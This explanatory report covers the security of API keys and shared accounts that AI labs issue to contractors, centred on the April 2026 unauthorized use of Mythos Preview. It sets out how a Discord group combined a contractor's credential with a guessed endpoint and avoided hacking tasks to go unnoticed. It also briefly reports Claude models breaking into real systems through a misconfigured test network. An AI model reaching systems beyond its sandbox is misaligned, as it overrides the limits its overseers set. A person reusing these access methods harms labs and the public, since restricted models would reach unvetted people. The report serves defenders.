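# Security of API keys and shared accounts that AI labs issue to outside contractors

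## Who outside an AI lab gets access to its models

AI labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the public access to most of their large AI models. They also give some outsiders more access than customers get. They are workers who write and grade training data, security testers, research groups that look for dangerous abilities, and companies that try a model before its release. Some of these people use unreleased models, or released models without the usual protective filters.

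Outsiders prove their right of access with credentials, such as passwords, hardware keys, tokens or API keys. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to show that it may use a service. Contractors' credentials are often stored on computers the lab does not run and used by people it did not hire. A security lapse at an outside company can therefore give unauthorized people access to a model the lab meant to keep from the public, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

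### One request, from program to answer

A lawyer working for a data vendor might write a hard question about contract law, which the vendor's software sends to an endpoint, the network address where one of Anthropic's models receives requests. According to *Authentication*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the message contains the model's name, the question, a limit on the answer's length and, in a dedicated header, the API key.

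Anthropic's servers then make two checks. Authentication identifies who or what is making the request by looking up the account the key belongs to. If the key has expired, this check fails and the program receives an error. Authorization determines what that account may do. Anthropic lets a customer divide its account into compartments called workspaces. A request for a workspace outside the key's permissions gets the same "not found" reply as a request for one that does not exist, so someone trying a stolen key cannot tell from the reply whether the workspace exists.

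If both checks succeed, the servers return the model's answer, and the service normally logs the time, the key and the model. Nothing in this sequence identifies the lawyer. The key is a bearer credential, meaning it works for whoever holds it.

The lawyer probably never handles the key. Anthropic advises developers to keep keys on their own servers, because anyone who opens a web page can read a key in that page's code. A worker would typically sign in to the vendor's website under a personal login, and the vendor's server would add the key to each request it sends to the lab. The vendor would then know which worker sent a request, but the lab would see only the key.

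Some organisations add their own access controls. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, requires its staff to sign in to a private network before they can reach a model. An internal proxy, a server that all requests pass through, checks a token on each request (METR, 2026). Only the researchers assigned to an unreleased model can prompt it or read its answers, and colleagues refer to it by an animal codename.

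### Logins, keys, service accounts and tokens

The type of credential determines whom a lab can identify and when access ends. A personal login belongs to one person. METR accepts only logins that use FIDO2, a standard that verifies the user's identity with a physical key or registered device instead of a password.

An API key issued to an organisation may not be tied to any person. Anthropic's older type, the workspace key, belongs to a workspace, and the company's documentation lists "No one" as the party it acts for. If the employee who created the key resigns, it keeps working until it expires, someone disables or deletes it, or the customer archives the workspace. Anthropic now encourages customers to use personal keys, which carry one user's permissions and stop working when that user loses access to the organisation.

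A service account is an identity for a program. Anthropic recommends one for any job that runs unattended or that several people share, so that the job does not break when someone leaves. The log shows which program made a request, but not necessarily who started the program. A service account's key is a static string, like the personal and workspace keys. It works until the expiry date its creator chose, but the creator can leave out the expiry date unless the organisation sets a maximum lifetime.

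Short-lived tokens replace static API keys. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes how a program obtains one. An administrator at the outside company first tells OpenAI which identity provider to trust. This is the system, often part of a cloud platform, that already confirms the identity of the company's programs. The administrator also writes a rule tying a particular program to a particular service account. When the program starts work, it gets a signed statement of identity from the provider and sends it to OpenAI. OpenAI verifies the signature, checks the statement against the rule and returns an access token. In OpenAI's example, a token issued at noon with a lifetime of 3,600 seconds stops working at one o'clock, regardless of when the program received it. The program must then repeat the exchange to continue.

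Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes tokens that expire in minutes, while AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its short-term keys to Anthropic's models last 12 hours by default. Anthropic also warns that if a company keeps a long-lived secret that can generate the identity statements used to get these tokens, that secret recreates the weakness of a long-lived key.

### The outsiders and their work

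Data and training vendors probably account for the most people with outside access. Labs train models partly on human judgment, so they need workers to write questions, compare answers and correct mistakes. For advanced models, those workers have to be experts. The vendor Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers and doctors for this work. According to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so one vendor can hold work for several competing labs.

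Roughly 50,000 people had access to models through Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an article on the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. They generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these people. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with a model, which requires a live connection, unlike rating a fixed set of answers.

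Labs also bring in security testers. Some do red-teaming, which means trying to make a model do what it should refuse to do. Others build simulated computer networks for a model to attack, so that the lab can measure its hacking ability. This work can go wrong even when no keys are stolen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests built by one outside partner. A configuration error had connected the supposedly sealed simulation to the internet.

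Independent evaluators exist because outsiders have reason to doubt a lab's assessment of its own product. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its safety decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows the unpublished material to evaluators, who report their evidence and conclusions. It works with METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

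Evaluators need early access to a model if their findings are to affect its release. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model before its release. The outside tests of GPT-5 covered subjects including offensive hacking, planning of laboratory work and deception. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment that compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release checkpoints. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a nonprofit, four rival companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) provided access to their most capable internal models within about a month. They also shared the raw chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before its answer.

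In autumn 2026, labs began hosting outside evaluators in their offices. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month stay by a team of six, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. People who work on a lab's own machines have less need for API keys on outside computers, though how much access evaluators should have is still disputed.

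Early-access partners are companies that want to use the model for their own purposes. Some prepare products for a launch. Others take part in a restricted release, in which a lab gives a model only to chosen organisations because it judges general access too dangerous. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview under a programme called Project Glasswing. It judged the model good enough at finding and exploiting serious software flaws to justify limiting it to selected defenders, according to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026). Apple and Goldman Sachs were among the recipients, according to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026). The Next Web reported that the programme found 10,000 critical flaws in a month.

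### Why a contractor's key can be worth more than a customer's

METR sorts the keys it holds by how much damage their loss would do. Keys to public models fall in the second-lowest of its four levels of sensitivity. The next level up covers keys to hidden chains of thought, non-public models, models without their production safeguards, and any model to which a government has restricted access. Ordinary customers cannot buy any of this access. Hidden chains of thought are useful to anyone trying to copy how a model reasons, an unreleased model may have abilities that no model on sale can match, and a model without safeguards may answer questions that the public version blocks.

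Labs often deliberately remove a model's safeguards for testing. Anthropic calls this standard in cybersecurity evaluations, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 without them. This makes sense because a tester would otherwise measure the filters as much as the model.

The removal on the human feedback platforms was a mistake. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. For eleven months, a setting meant for internal use disabled their blocking on those platforms and the logging of what they flagged. Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search every message users had sent in that period. The search marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from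 deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations with potential dual use. This is fairly good evidence that the gap caused little harm, but it doesn't show that the vendors' screening would have kept a determined person out.

Even an evaluator's least sensitive key can be valuable because of the volume of use it allows. In March 2026 an attacker stole a METR key that worked only with public models. The attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, according to METR's account of its security incidents (METR, 2026). The developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to limit use, and at the time METR had no way to set a spending limit on such a key.

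### Using a model without possessing it

A thief with a stolen key can send questions to the servers that hold a model's weights and receive answers, but the weights stay on the servers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND, defines weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. A later RAND study on protecting labs' know-how notes that a lab can centralise weights on secured servers, whereas research ideas spread through documents, conversations and people's heads.

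Someone who copied a model's weights could run it on private hardware indefinitely, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the lab would have no technical way to stop them. A stolen key works only through the lab's service, so the lab can end the access by revoking the key, which means disabling it there. On Anthropic's platform, an administrator can disable a key from a web page, either reversibly or permanently. When Anthropic learned in April 2026 that contractors had obtained a key that gave access to Mythos Preview, it contained the problem within 90 minutes, and nobody had taken any weights.

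Those 90 minutes began when Anthropic found out, and the route had already been open for several weeks. Similarly, METR's thief had three weeks before anyone revoked the key. Even after a key is revoked, the intruder can still use any answers they saved, such as a working attack on a piece of software or a collection of the model's outputs.

### Who might want the access

Some intruders are merely curious. Jungco describes a private group on the chat service Discord whose members seek out unreleased AI models and reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Such intruders may intend no harm, but they show that outsiders can get in this way, and they may share what they find.

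Running a large model is expensive, so someone who steals a key can profit by reselling access at a discount while the rightful holder or the lab pays for the usage. In May 2026 METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. The hackers appeared to be financially motivated and may have wanted access to frontier models. They used AI agents heavily to automate their search for weaknesses, tried to phish staff, and bombarded login services with passwords (credential stuffing).

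A competitor could use a model's answers in bulk for distillation, which means training its own model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. This gives the competitor's model some of the stronger model's ability without access to its weights. Outputs from an unreleased model would give the competitor a head start, and raw chains of thought would be especially useful training data.

States have the widest range of motives, from espionage to catching up with a rival country's industry. They have an obvious reason to want a model such as Mythos Preview, which in several attempts completed a simulated 32-step cyberattack that would take professionals days. Anthropic (2026) argued in its September threat intelligence report that AI is more dangerous because it helps throughout an attack, letting adversaries move faster against more targets with fewer resources, than because it can mass-produce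 exploits alone. A patient intelligence service might get access through a job at a vendor instead of stealing a key. Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got such a job, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

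## The Mythos Preview incident of April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, the programme for the model's restricted release. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people outside the programme had been using the model since the day of the announcement. They belonged to a private Discord channel, and one of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models.

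Most press coverage of the case is based on that one Bloomberg article and a short statement from Anthropic. The retellings differ on whether the group used one contractor's own access or used accounts and keys that several contractors shared.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. The model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser in testing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. It also wrote working exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find serious flaws overnight and woke to finished exploits. A general release would have given attackers the same help before software makers could fix their products.

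Anthropic went to software makers first. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported on 8 April that the partners would use the model to look for weaknesses in their own products. The Next Web lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions about 40 further organisations. Anthropic added $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026) reports that by 21 April Mozilla had used the model to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

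David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He may be right in general, but the reported leak started with the vendors that help Anthropic develop and test its models, which are not on the public list of partners. Anthropic has only a small number of these vendors, according to *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times. Even a few vendors can involve many people, such as the roughly 50,000 on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, though it is unclear how many of them, if any, could reach Mythos Preview.

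Anthropic expanded the programme after the incident. On 2 June, six weeks after Bloomberg's article, it was adding 150 organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

### From the launch to Bloomberg's report

Outsiders had clues about the model before the launch. A security lapse had left details of Mythos in a publicly readable database, and Fortune then revealed that the model existed. Hackers had also breached the data vendor Mercor and exposed information about Anthropic's other models. The Discord group collected such clues as a hobby. It ran bots that searched the code-sharing site GitHub for traces of unreleased models, according to Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission*.

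According to Bloomberg, on 7 April the group combined one member's working access, which came from a job at an Anthropic contractor, with the Mercor data, which showed how Anthropic had named and placed earlier models. From this the group correctly guessed where the new model would be.

The members then used Mythos Preview regularly for tasks such as "building simple websites" (Bloomberg, quoted in Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*). They avoided cybersecurity work. Hart (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating* that they did so partly because they wanted to play with a new model and partly because hacking tasks could have alerted Anthropic. Hart also points out that a reporter, not Anthropic, uncovered the access. Bloomberg published its article on 21 April.

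### What Anthropic confirmed

In its first statement, Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" to the model "through one of our third-party vendor environments". A vendor environment is the set of systems that an outside company uses to do its work for a lab. Anthropic did not confirm that the access had happened.

Anthropic also had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). This early finding was little reassurance about the model itself, because the group could get the model's answers without leaving the vendor environment.

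Later information settled that the access was real: as the previous section described, contractors had obtained a key to the model.

It is less clear who ran the vendor environment. AFP describes a computer system reserved for Anthropic's external vendors, which sounds like something Anthropic set up. The Next Web blames a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's controls. If Anthropic ran the system, it could have set every permission itself, but if the vendor ran it, Anthropic was also relying on the vendor's settings to keep people away from the model.

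### What Bloomberg saw and what it was told

Bloomberg cited documentation and one person familiar with the matter, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Bloomberg also received screenshots and a live demonstration of the model.

A live demonstration is strong evidence that the access worked that day, but it can't establish when the access began, how the group got it or what else the members did with it. For those details, Bloomberg relied largely on its source, whom Gizmodo's summary identifies as the person whose job at the contractor provided the access. That person would know the facts first hand, but would also have a strong motive to make the group look harmless. The source told Bloomberg that the members were "interested in playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them". That may well be true,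 but an outsider would need Anthropic's usage logs to check it.

The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic did not address this claim in its statement. Of the unconfirmed claims, this is the most worrying, because it would mean the weakness was not limited to one rushed launch.

### What remains unknown

None of the reports names the vendor whose employee supplied the access. Several mention Mercor, but as the source of the information behind the guess, not as that vendor. Readers of short summaries could easily confuse the two roles.

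How long the group had access is also uncertain. Bloomberg's dates give about two weeks of use, from 7 to 21 April. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April that the group still had access, but was repeating Bloomberg's reporting from two days earlier, so the group may already have lost access by the 23rd. None of the coverage gives the date Anthropic closed the route.

It is also unknown whether anyone else found the same way in. Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum could get access, then "it's already been breached by China". He inferred this from how easy the access had been and offered no evidence of a second intruder. Pia Hüsch, a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, was more cautious, telling Hart that the case illustrates how many people could do this without sophisticated technical means.

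Anthropic published a much larger review in September, but it does not fill these gaps. The company searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet during tests, not for signs that strangers had reached a model.

### One contractor's access or shared keys

Most outlets that summarised Bloomberg's article describe a single person's access. SiliconANGLE refers to the credentials of one forum member who works for a contractor. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* gives the same description, and AFP mentions access that one of the users had as a worker for a contractor.

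The other version comes from the security trade press. It appears in HEAL Security's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Exclusive Cyber Tool Mythos*, a copy of an article from Cyber Security News, and in Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool*, a copy of a post from the blog CISO Whisperer. Both report that the intruders exploited "shared accounts and API keys belonging to authorized contractors" and credit Bloomberg for this.

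The two articles use identical wording, so one writer probably copied the other or both copied a third text, and they should count as one source. AFP, SiliconANGLE, The Decoder and Hart all worked from the same Bloomberg article, and none of them mentions shared accounts. Security Boulevard still calls shared credentials "the documented access vector", which is more than its evidence supports.

The single-contractor version is therefore better supported. Both could still be partly true, since the member's credential might have been a key that a whole team at the contractor used. The later finding that contractors had obtained a key fits either version, because it does not show how many people normally used the key. Shared accounts do cause serious problems, but the Mythos case is not proof of them.

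Shane Fry, the chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, gives a third version. In eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, he says the users got in "reportedly by just changing a model name". Fry was commenting from outside and may have been describing the same guess in other words. A request to Anthropic's service contains the model's name, so asking for a different model can be as simple as changing that name. Other systems give each model its own address. In both designs, the service has to check whether the user is allowed to use the requested model.

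### Why a hidden address does not control access

Someone who knows the addresses of a few endpoints can guess others that follow the same pattern. If a lab relies only on keeping an address secret, anyone who guesses it can use the endpoint. Access should instead depend on whether the user is authorized.

Addresses make poor secrets because people choose them to follow a pattern. Suppose a lab's naming habits leave 1,000 plausible addresses for its next model. A program that tries one every second would try them all in under 17 minutes. A key made of 128 random bits, by contrast, has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a program testing a billion every second would need roughly 10^22 years.

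People also don't treat addresses as secrets. They write them into programs, documentation and support tickets, and every legitimate user learns them. A lab can revoke one person's key without affecting anyone else's, but moving an endpoint to an address that person doesn't know disrupts all of its users.

A leaked naming pattern does more damage than a leaked address because it also reveals the addresses of future models. The Mercor breach seems to have had this effect. It exposed information about older models, which the group used to find a new one. Anthropic's announcement may then have given the group the model's official name, the last detail it needed, which would explain why the guess succeeded on launch day.

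Security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told Hart that this was an "entirely imaginable" failure of a kind the industry had been dealing with for 20 years. Hart adds that the Mercor breach was public before the launch, so Anthropic had reason to assume that outsiders knew its habits.

Keeping an address secret still reduces casual probing, and IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) recommends handling the addresses of preview models as rigorously as a company's main login systems. A service can also make guessing harder by giving the same reply whether a guess is wrong or the user lacks permission, as Anthropic's platform does for workspaces. But this only helps if the service checks permissions.

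The group needed a valid credential as well as the address. Authentication, the check on who is asking, apparently worked, because the credential belonged to a real contractor. The failure seems to have been in authorization, the check on what that contractor may use. People who could use Anthropic's other models apparently needed only the address to use Mythos Preview too.

### Which control would have broken the chain

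The reported chain has four links: a valid credential, a guessed address, a service that accepted the request, and use that went unnoticed.

Better credentials would probably not have been enough. Summer Fowler, one of the experts IANS consulted, recommends short-lived credentials for outside AI testing, along with strict separation of vendors and detailed logs. Short-lived credentials protect well against a thief who finds an old key, but The Next Web describes the contractor's worker as currently employed, and a current worker gets a new token when the old one expires. A physical security key would have made it harder for the other members to sign in by themselves, but the worker could still have signed in and typed their questions for them.

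After the Mercor breach, Anthropic could easily have given the new model a random, unguessable address, which would probably have stopped the group on 7 April. But the protection would have lasted only until somebody leaked the address, and the group had bots looking for such leaks.

The strongest candidate is a permission check for each model that refuses access by default. The server checks whether the credential has been granted permission to use Mythos Preview and, if not, returns an error, even when the holder has a valid key and the correct address.

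Such a check has to apply to each person separately. If some of the worker's colleagues were testing Mythos Preview, the vendor as a whole may have had permission to use it, and a check on the vendor's key would have let the group in. At METR, for example, only the researchers assigned to an unreleased model can prompt it. The worker probably had no such assignment, because an assigned tester would not have needed to guess where the model was. If so, permissions for each person and model would have blocked the group's first request. They would not have stopped an assigned tester from sharing the model with friends.

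Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that access controls are "a policy, not an architecture" and that policies fail. His criticism fits a written rule that contractors must not look for other models, but it applies much less to a check that a server runs on every request. The most likely explanation for the incident is that such a check was missing or too broad.

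Monitoring would have shortened the episode but not prevented it. Olejnik told Hart that Anthropic can log and track the use of its models. That should have been easier than usual with so few permitted users. A search for hacking would have found little, since the group was building websites. Comparing the accounts that used Mythos Preview with a list of the people allowed to use it could have exposed the group within a day. But if Anthropic had such a list, the server could have used it to block the group from the start.

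## Why possession of a key is enough, and how keys leak

The people who reached Mythos Preview used a contractor's working access. Their requests probably looked like any other contractor's, because an API key proves only that the sender has the key.

### What a bearer credential proves

The usual definition of a bearer token comes from *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a specification for sending access tokens over the web. Anybody who has a bearer token can use it "in any way that any other party in possession of it can", without proving control of a cryptographic key or anything else. An ordinary API key fits this definition. Jones and Hardt were writing for OAuth, a system for issuing tokens to programs, but they note that their method works with bearer tokens from any source.

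By contrast, a FIDO2 security key is a credential tied to a device. At each sign-in, the service sends a new random challenge, the device signs it with a private key that stays on the device, and the service checks the signature. A thief who records the exchange can't reuse it, because the next challenge will be different. Sender-constrained tokens require a similar proof from a program when it makes a request.

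A user can log in very securely and still receive a bearer credential that can be stolen. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind FIDO2, says its technology stops phishing and credential stuffing at login, but it recommends further protection against the theft of bearer tokens. For example, a contractor might sign in to a lab's website with a hardware key, create an API key and paste it into a script. Anyone who steals the script can then use the API key without the hardware key.

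### When possession and permission come apart

A lab's server can't check what the lab and the contractor agreed unless someone has turned the agreement into settings.

Suppose a contractor lends her key to a colleague on the same project because his own has not arrived. He uses the model the lab intended to do the work it is paying for. The lab may still have forbidden the loan, for example because it wanted the vendor to vet each user by name. The server accepts his requests because they are identical to hers. Narrower permissions would not help, since he only makes requests that her key allows. The loan may cause trouble months later, when he has moved to another project and still has the key in his notes.

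Now suppose a contractor whose job is to grade one model's answers uses her own key to try another model. A server can catch this because the request contains the model's name. Under Jones and Hardt's specification, a server should return "invalid_token" if the token is expired or revoked, and "insufficient_scope" if the token is valid but has too few privileges. But the specification leaves each service to define its own scopes, the sets of things a token allows. A service could therefore follow the specification and still have a single scope that covers every model. In that case, the only restriction on the contractor is her instructions, as may have happened with Mythos Preview.

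On 26 November 2024, a group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator, opened it to everyone before its public release. They put up a page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and demonstrations, where any visitor could type a description and receive a video of up to ten seconds. OpenAI had invited the artists to test Sora, so their access was legitimate. They objected to unpaid testing and to what they saw as a publicity exercise, according to *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024).

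The page sent the testers' credentials with each visitor's request, so visitors needed no key of their own. A data vendor's server does much the same when it adds its key to each worker's request. Tibor Blaho, a developer who examined the page's code, found that it called OpenAI's service with fixed authentication data, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). Digital Trends also describes a public front end running on authentication tokens. Tying the credentials to one machine would not have stopped the visitors, because the testers could have run the page from that machine.

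OpenAI told The Decoder that artists in the programme had to use the tool responsibly and not share confidential details. Those rules gave OpenAI grounds for a complaint, but they could not block a request. About three hours after the page appeared, OpenAI cut off all the artists with early access, according to Quartz. Hundreds of artists had taken part in Sora's development, so many who had nothing to do with the protest probably lost access too. OpenAI could have spared them by revoking only the credentials behind the page, if it could tell which ones those were.

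Goldman points out that a leak of Sora's code and weights would have been far more serious.

### Published code

Most people who leak a key don't mean to. A developer puts a key in a script, or in a settings file beside it, and later uploads the whole folder to GitHub. If the repository (the project's folder on GitHub) is public, anyone can read the key. Deleting the key from the current version doesn't remove it from earlier versions, which remain in the project's history.

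Thieves can find keys in public GitHub repositories without much searching, because GitHub publishes a live feed of changes to those repositories. Dylan Ayrey, who created TruffleHog, a tool that finds secrets in code, told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that his company watches the feed to warn owners and has evidence that attackers watch it too. If a key has been public for an hour, an attacker may already have it.

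The best-known count of such leaks comes from GitGuardian, which sells secret detection and so benefits when the problem looks large. It found 23.8 million secrets in code published on GitHub during 2024, 25% more than the year before. About 4.6% of the public repositories it scanned contained at least one. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the total depends on what GitGuardian counts as a secret and that a detected secret may never have worked. The total also covers every kind of password and key, so it doesn't show how many AI keys leak.

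Keys to unreleased AI models leaked this way twice in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In one case, KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, reported on 1 May that a member of xAI's technical staff had left a key on GitHub that could query at least 60 private or specially trained models. These included an unreleased version of the Grok chatbot and models that appeared to have been trained on internal data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian had alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked 59 days later, on 30 April, when it contacted xAI's security team directly. The team told GitGuardian to use the company's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. The repository disappeared a few hours later.

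On 13 July 2025, an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a US government cost-cutting body, published a script containing another xAI key. This key gave access to at least 52 models, the newest four days old. The script came down soon after the security consultant Philippe Caturegli emailed a warning, but the key still worked when KrebsOnSecurity (2025) published its article the next day. Anyone who had already copied the key could therefore still use it.

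The reports don't describe either leaker as a contractor. The July article calls the earlier leaker "another DOGE employee", but the May article describes a technical staff member at xAI. The May article is probably right, because it was the original investigation and the July article mentions the case only in passing. The two leaks are good evidence that a single key can expose dozens of unreleased models, but they don't show that contractors are more careless than employees. A lab that replaced its contractors with staff would still face the same risk.

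### The CISA contractor's leak

In an example from outside AI, a contractor's employee leaked credentials belonging to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government body that teaches other organisations how to prevent breaches. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported on 18 May that the employee, who worked for Nightwing, kept copies of the agency's files in a public GitHub repository named "Private-CISA". The repository dated from 13 November 2025 and contained administrator credentials for three accounts on Amazon's cloud for government customers, along with a file of readable passwords for dozens of internal systems.

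By default, GitHub blocks users from publishing secrets it recognises, but the contractor had switched the block off. The contractor probably knew the risk. Brian Krebs, who runs KrebsOnSecurity, wrote in a comment under his article that the repository also held the contractor's certificates from a dozen security courses.

Accounts differ on whether the leak was deliberate. KrebsOnSecurity's follow-up calls it intentional, while Cybersecurity Dive calls it accidental. The contractor plainly meant to upload the files, but may not have meant strangers to use them. CISA concluded in its own review, published in July, that the contractor had copied the files to a personal account to build cloud systems independently. Caturegli suspected the contractor was simply moving work between an office laptop and a home computer. In both explanations the contractor was taking a shortcut, which is harder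 to screen for than malicious intent.

The repository went offline soon after KrebsOnSecurity and Caturegli's firm contacted CISA on 15 May. The Amazon keys worked for another 48 hours. On 20 May, Ayrey found that one leaked private key still opened every code repository in the agency's IT organisation on GitHub. CISA later blamed the delay on the complexity of its systems and their connections to federal and industry partners. When an organisation replaces a key it uses in many places, it has to update each of those places, and it may hesitate to disable the old key until it has finished.

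CISA reported that its logs showed no use of the leaked credentials outside its own environments. That report can't be complete, because Caturegli had tested the Amazon keys and confirmed that they worked. The agency may have left out his harmless test. The worst exposure was probably shorter than the six months that headlines suggested, since Ayrey's company found that some of the most sensitive secrets had appeared only in late April.

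Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at GitGuardian, told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that CISA had ignored nine automated alerts. But GitGuardian sends these alerts to the account that published the secret, so they probably reached the contractor and not the agency, which says its response began on 15 May. At xAI, too, the first alert went to the employee. A lab could easily be in this position with a vendor, with the warning going to the person who made the mistake instead of the organisation that can revoke the key.

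CISA has since restricted uploads from its systems to public repositories, which helps on machines it manages. Adam Boileau, a co-host of the security podcast *Risky Business*, doubted that any technical control could stop a contractor from using a personal GitHub account outside the agency's view. He is right about a contractor's own computer, but the agency controlled the credentials, and giving them shorter lifetimes would have made the copies less useful.

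### Web pages and configuration files

A website can publish a key that its developer never wrote into the code. Developers often keep keys in a configuration file on the server and refer to them in the code by name. Before the site goes live, a build tool combines the site's scripts into a bundle, one large file that visitors' browsers download. A badly configured tool can replace the name with the key itself. The original code still contains only the name, but any visitor can open the bundle and read the key.

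In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) measured how often websites expose keys. They searched a September 2025 archive of the landing pages of about 10 million popular websites, including all the files a browser loads with each page. Using TruffleHog, they found about two million strings that looked like credentials for 14 services. They then tested each string with a harmless request, such as asking Amazon which account a key belonged to, and counted the string only if the service accepted it.

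Of the two million matches, 1,748 were working credentials. Most of the false matches were for GitHub credentials, which look like many other identifiers on the web. The working credentials appeared on 9,804 websites and included some belonging to a major international bank and a national energy company. About 84% of the exposures were in JavaScript, the code that runs in a visitor's browser. At least 62% of those were in bundles, so a search of the original code would have missed them.

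OpenAI was the only AI lab among the 14 services. The researchers found 1,037 strings formatted like its keys, of which 181 still worked. Most of the rest were real-looking keys that OpenAI or their owners had already disabled. The true number of exposed AI keys must be higher, since the study covered no keys from Anthropic, Google's AI services or xAI and looked only at landing pages. The researchers did not sort the owners by their relationship to OpenAI, but most were probably ordinary customers, whose keys give access only to publicly sold models. A contractor who builds a small web tool for a team could expose a more valuable key in the same way.

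The exposures lasted an average of 12 months. Only about 10% ended within the first month, which suggests that few owners notice on their own. OpenAI keys were exposed for less time, partly because OpenAI's service is newer than most of the others.

Demir and colleagues then emailed the owners. They reached 1,727 websites and checked the results every day for two weeks:

| | Before the emails | After 14 days | Change |
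|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures still on web pages | 1,405 | 706 | −50% |
| Credentials that still worked | 1,175 | 865 | −26% |

The researchers tried to notify every affected owner, so they had no comparison group. But exposures normally fell by about 10% in a month, so the emails almost certainly caused most of the drop. Exposures of OpenAI keys fell the most, by 71%.

The gap between the two rows matters more than the improvement because many owners removed the key from the page but left it valid, so anyone with a saved copy could still use it. After about six months, 660 credentials still worked. The number of exposures had also risen again to 1,019, probably because owners had accidentally republished some keys.

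The replies help explain this. Of the 53 recipients who acknowledged the warning, 39 had not known about the exposure. Some had thought their keys were read-only and therefore safe to publish, then learned that the keys allowed more. One developer had known all along and had scrambled the key to hide it from scanners.

### Malware, messages and documents

Demir and colleagues left malware out of their study, and a search of public pages would not find its victims. Malware on a contractor's computer can read configuration files, passwords saved in the browser and keys in the memory of running programs. The passwords in the CISA repository, which seem to have come from a Firefox browser, show how many one person's computer can hold. Attackers can also hide malware in software that developers install, as they did in 2026 with LiteLLM, a tool for sending requests to different companies' models.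 In such a case the contractor may have done nothing careless, and no scanner will send a warning, because the key never appears in public.

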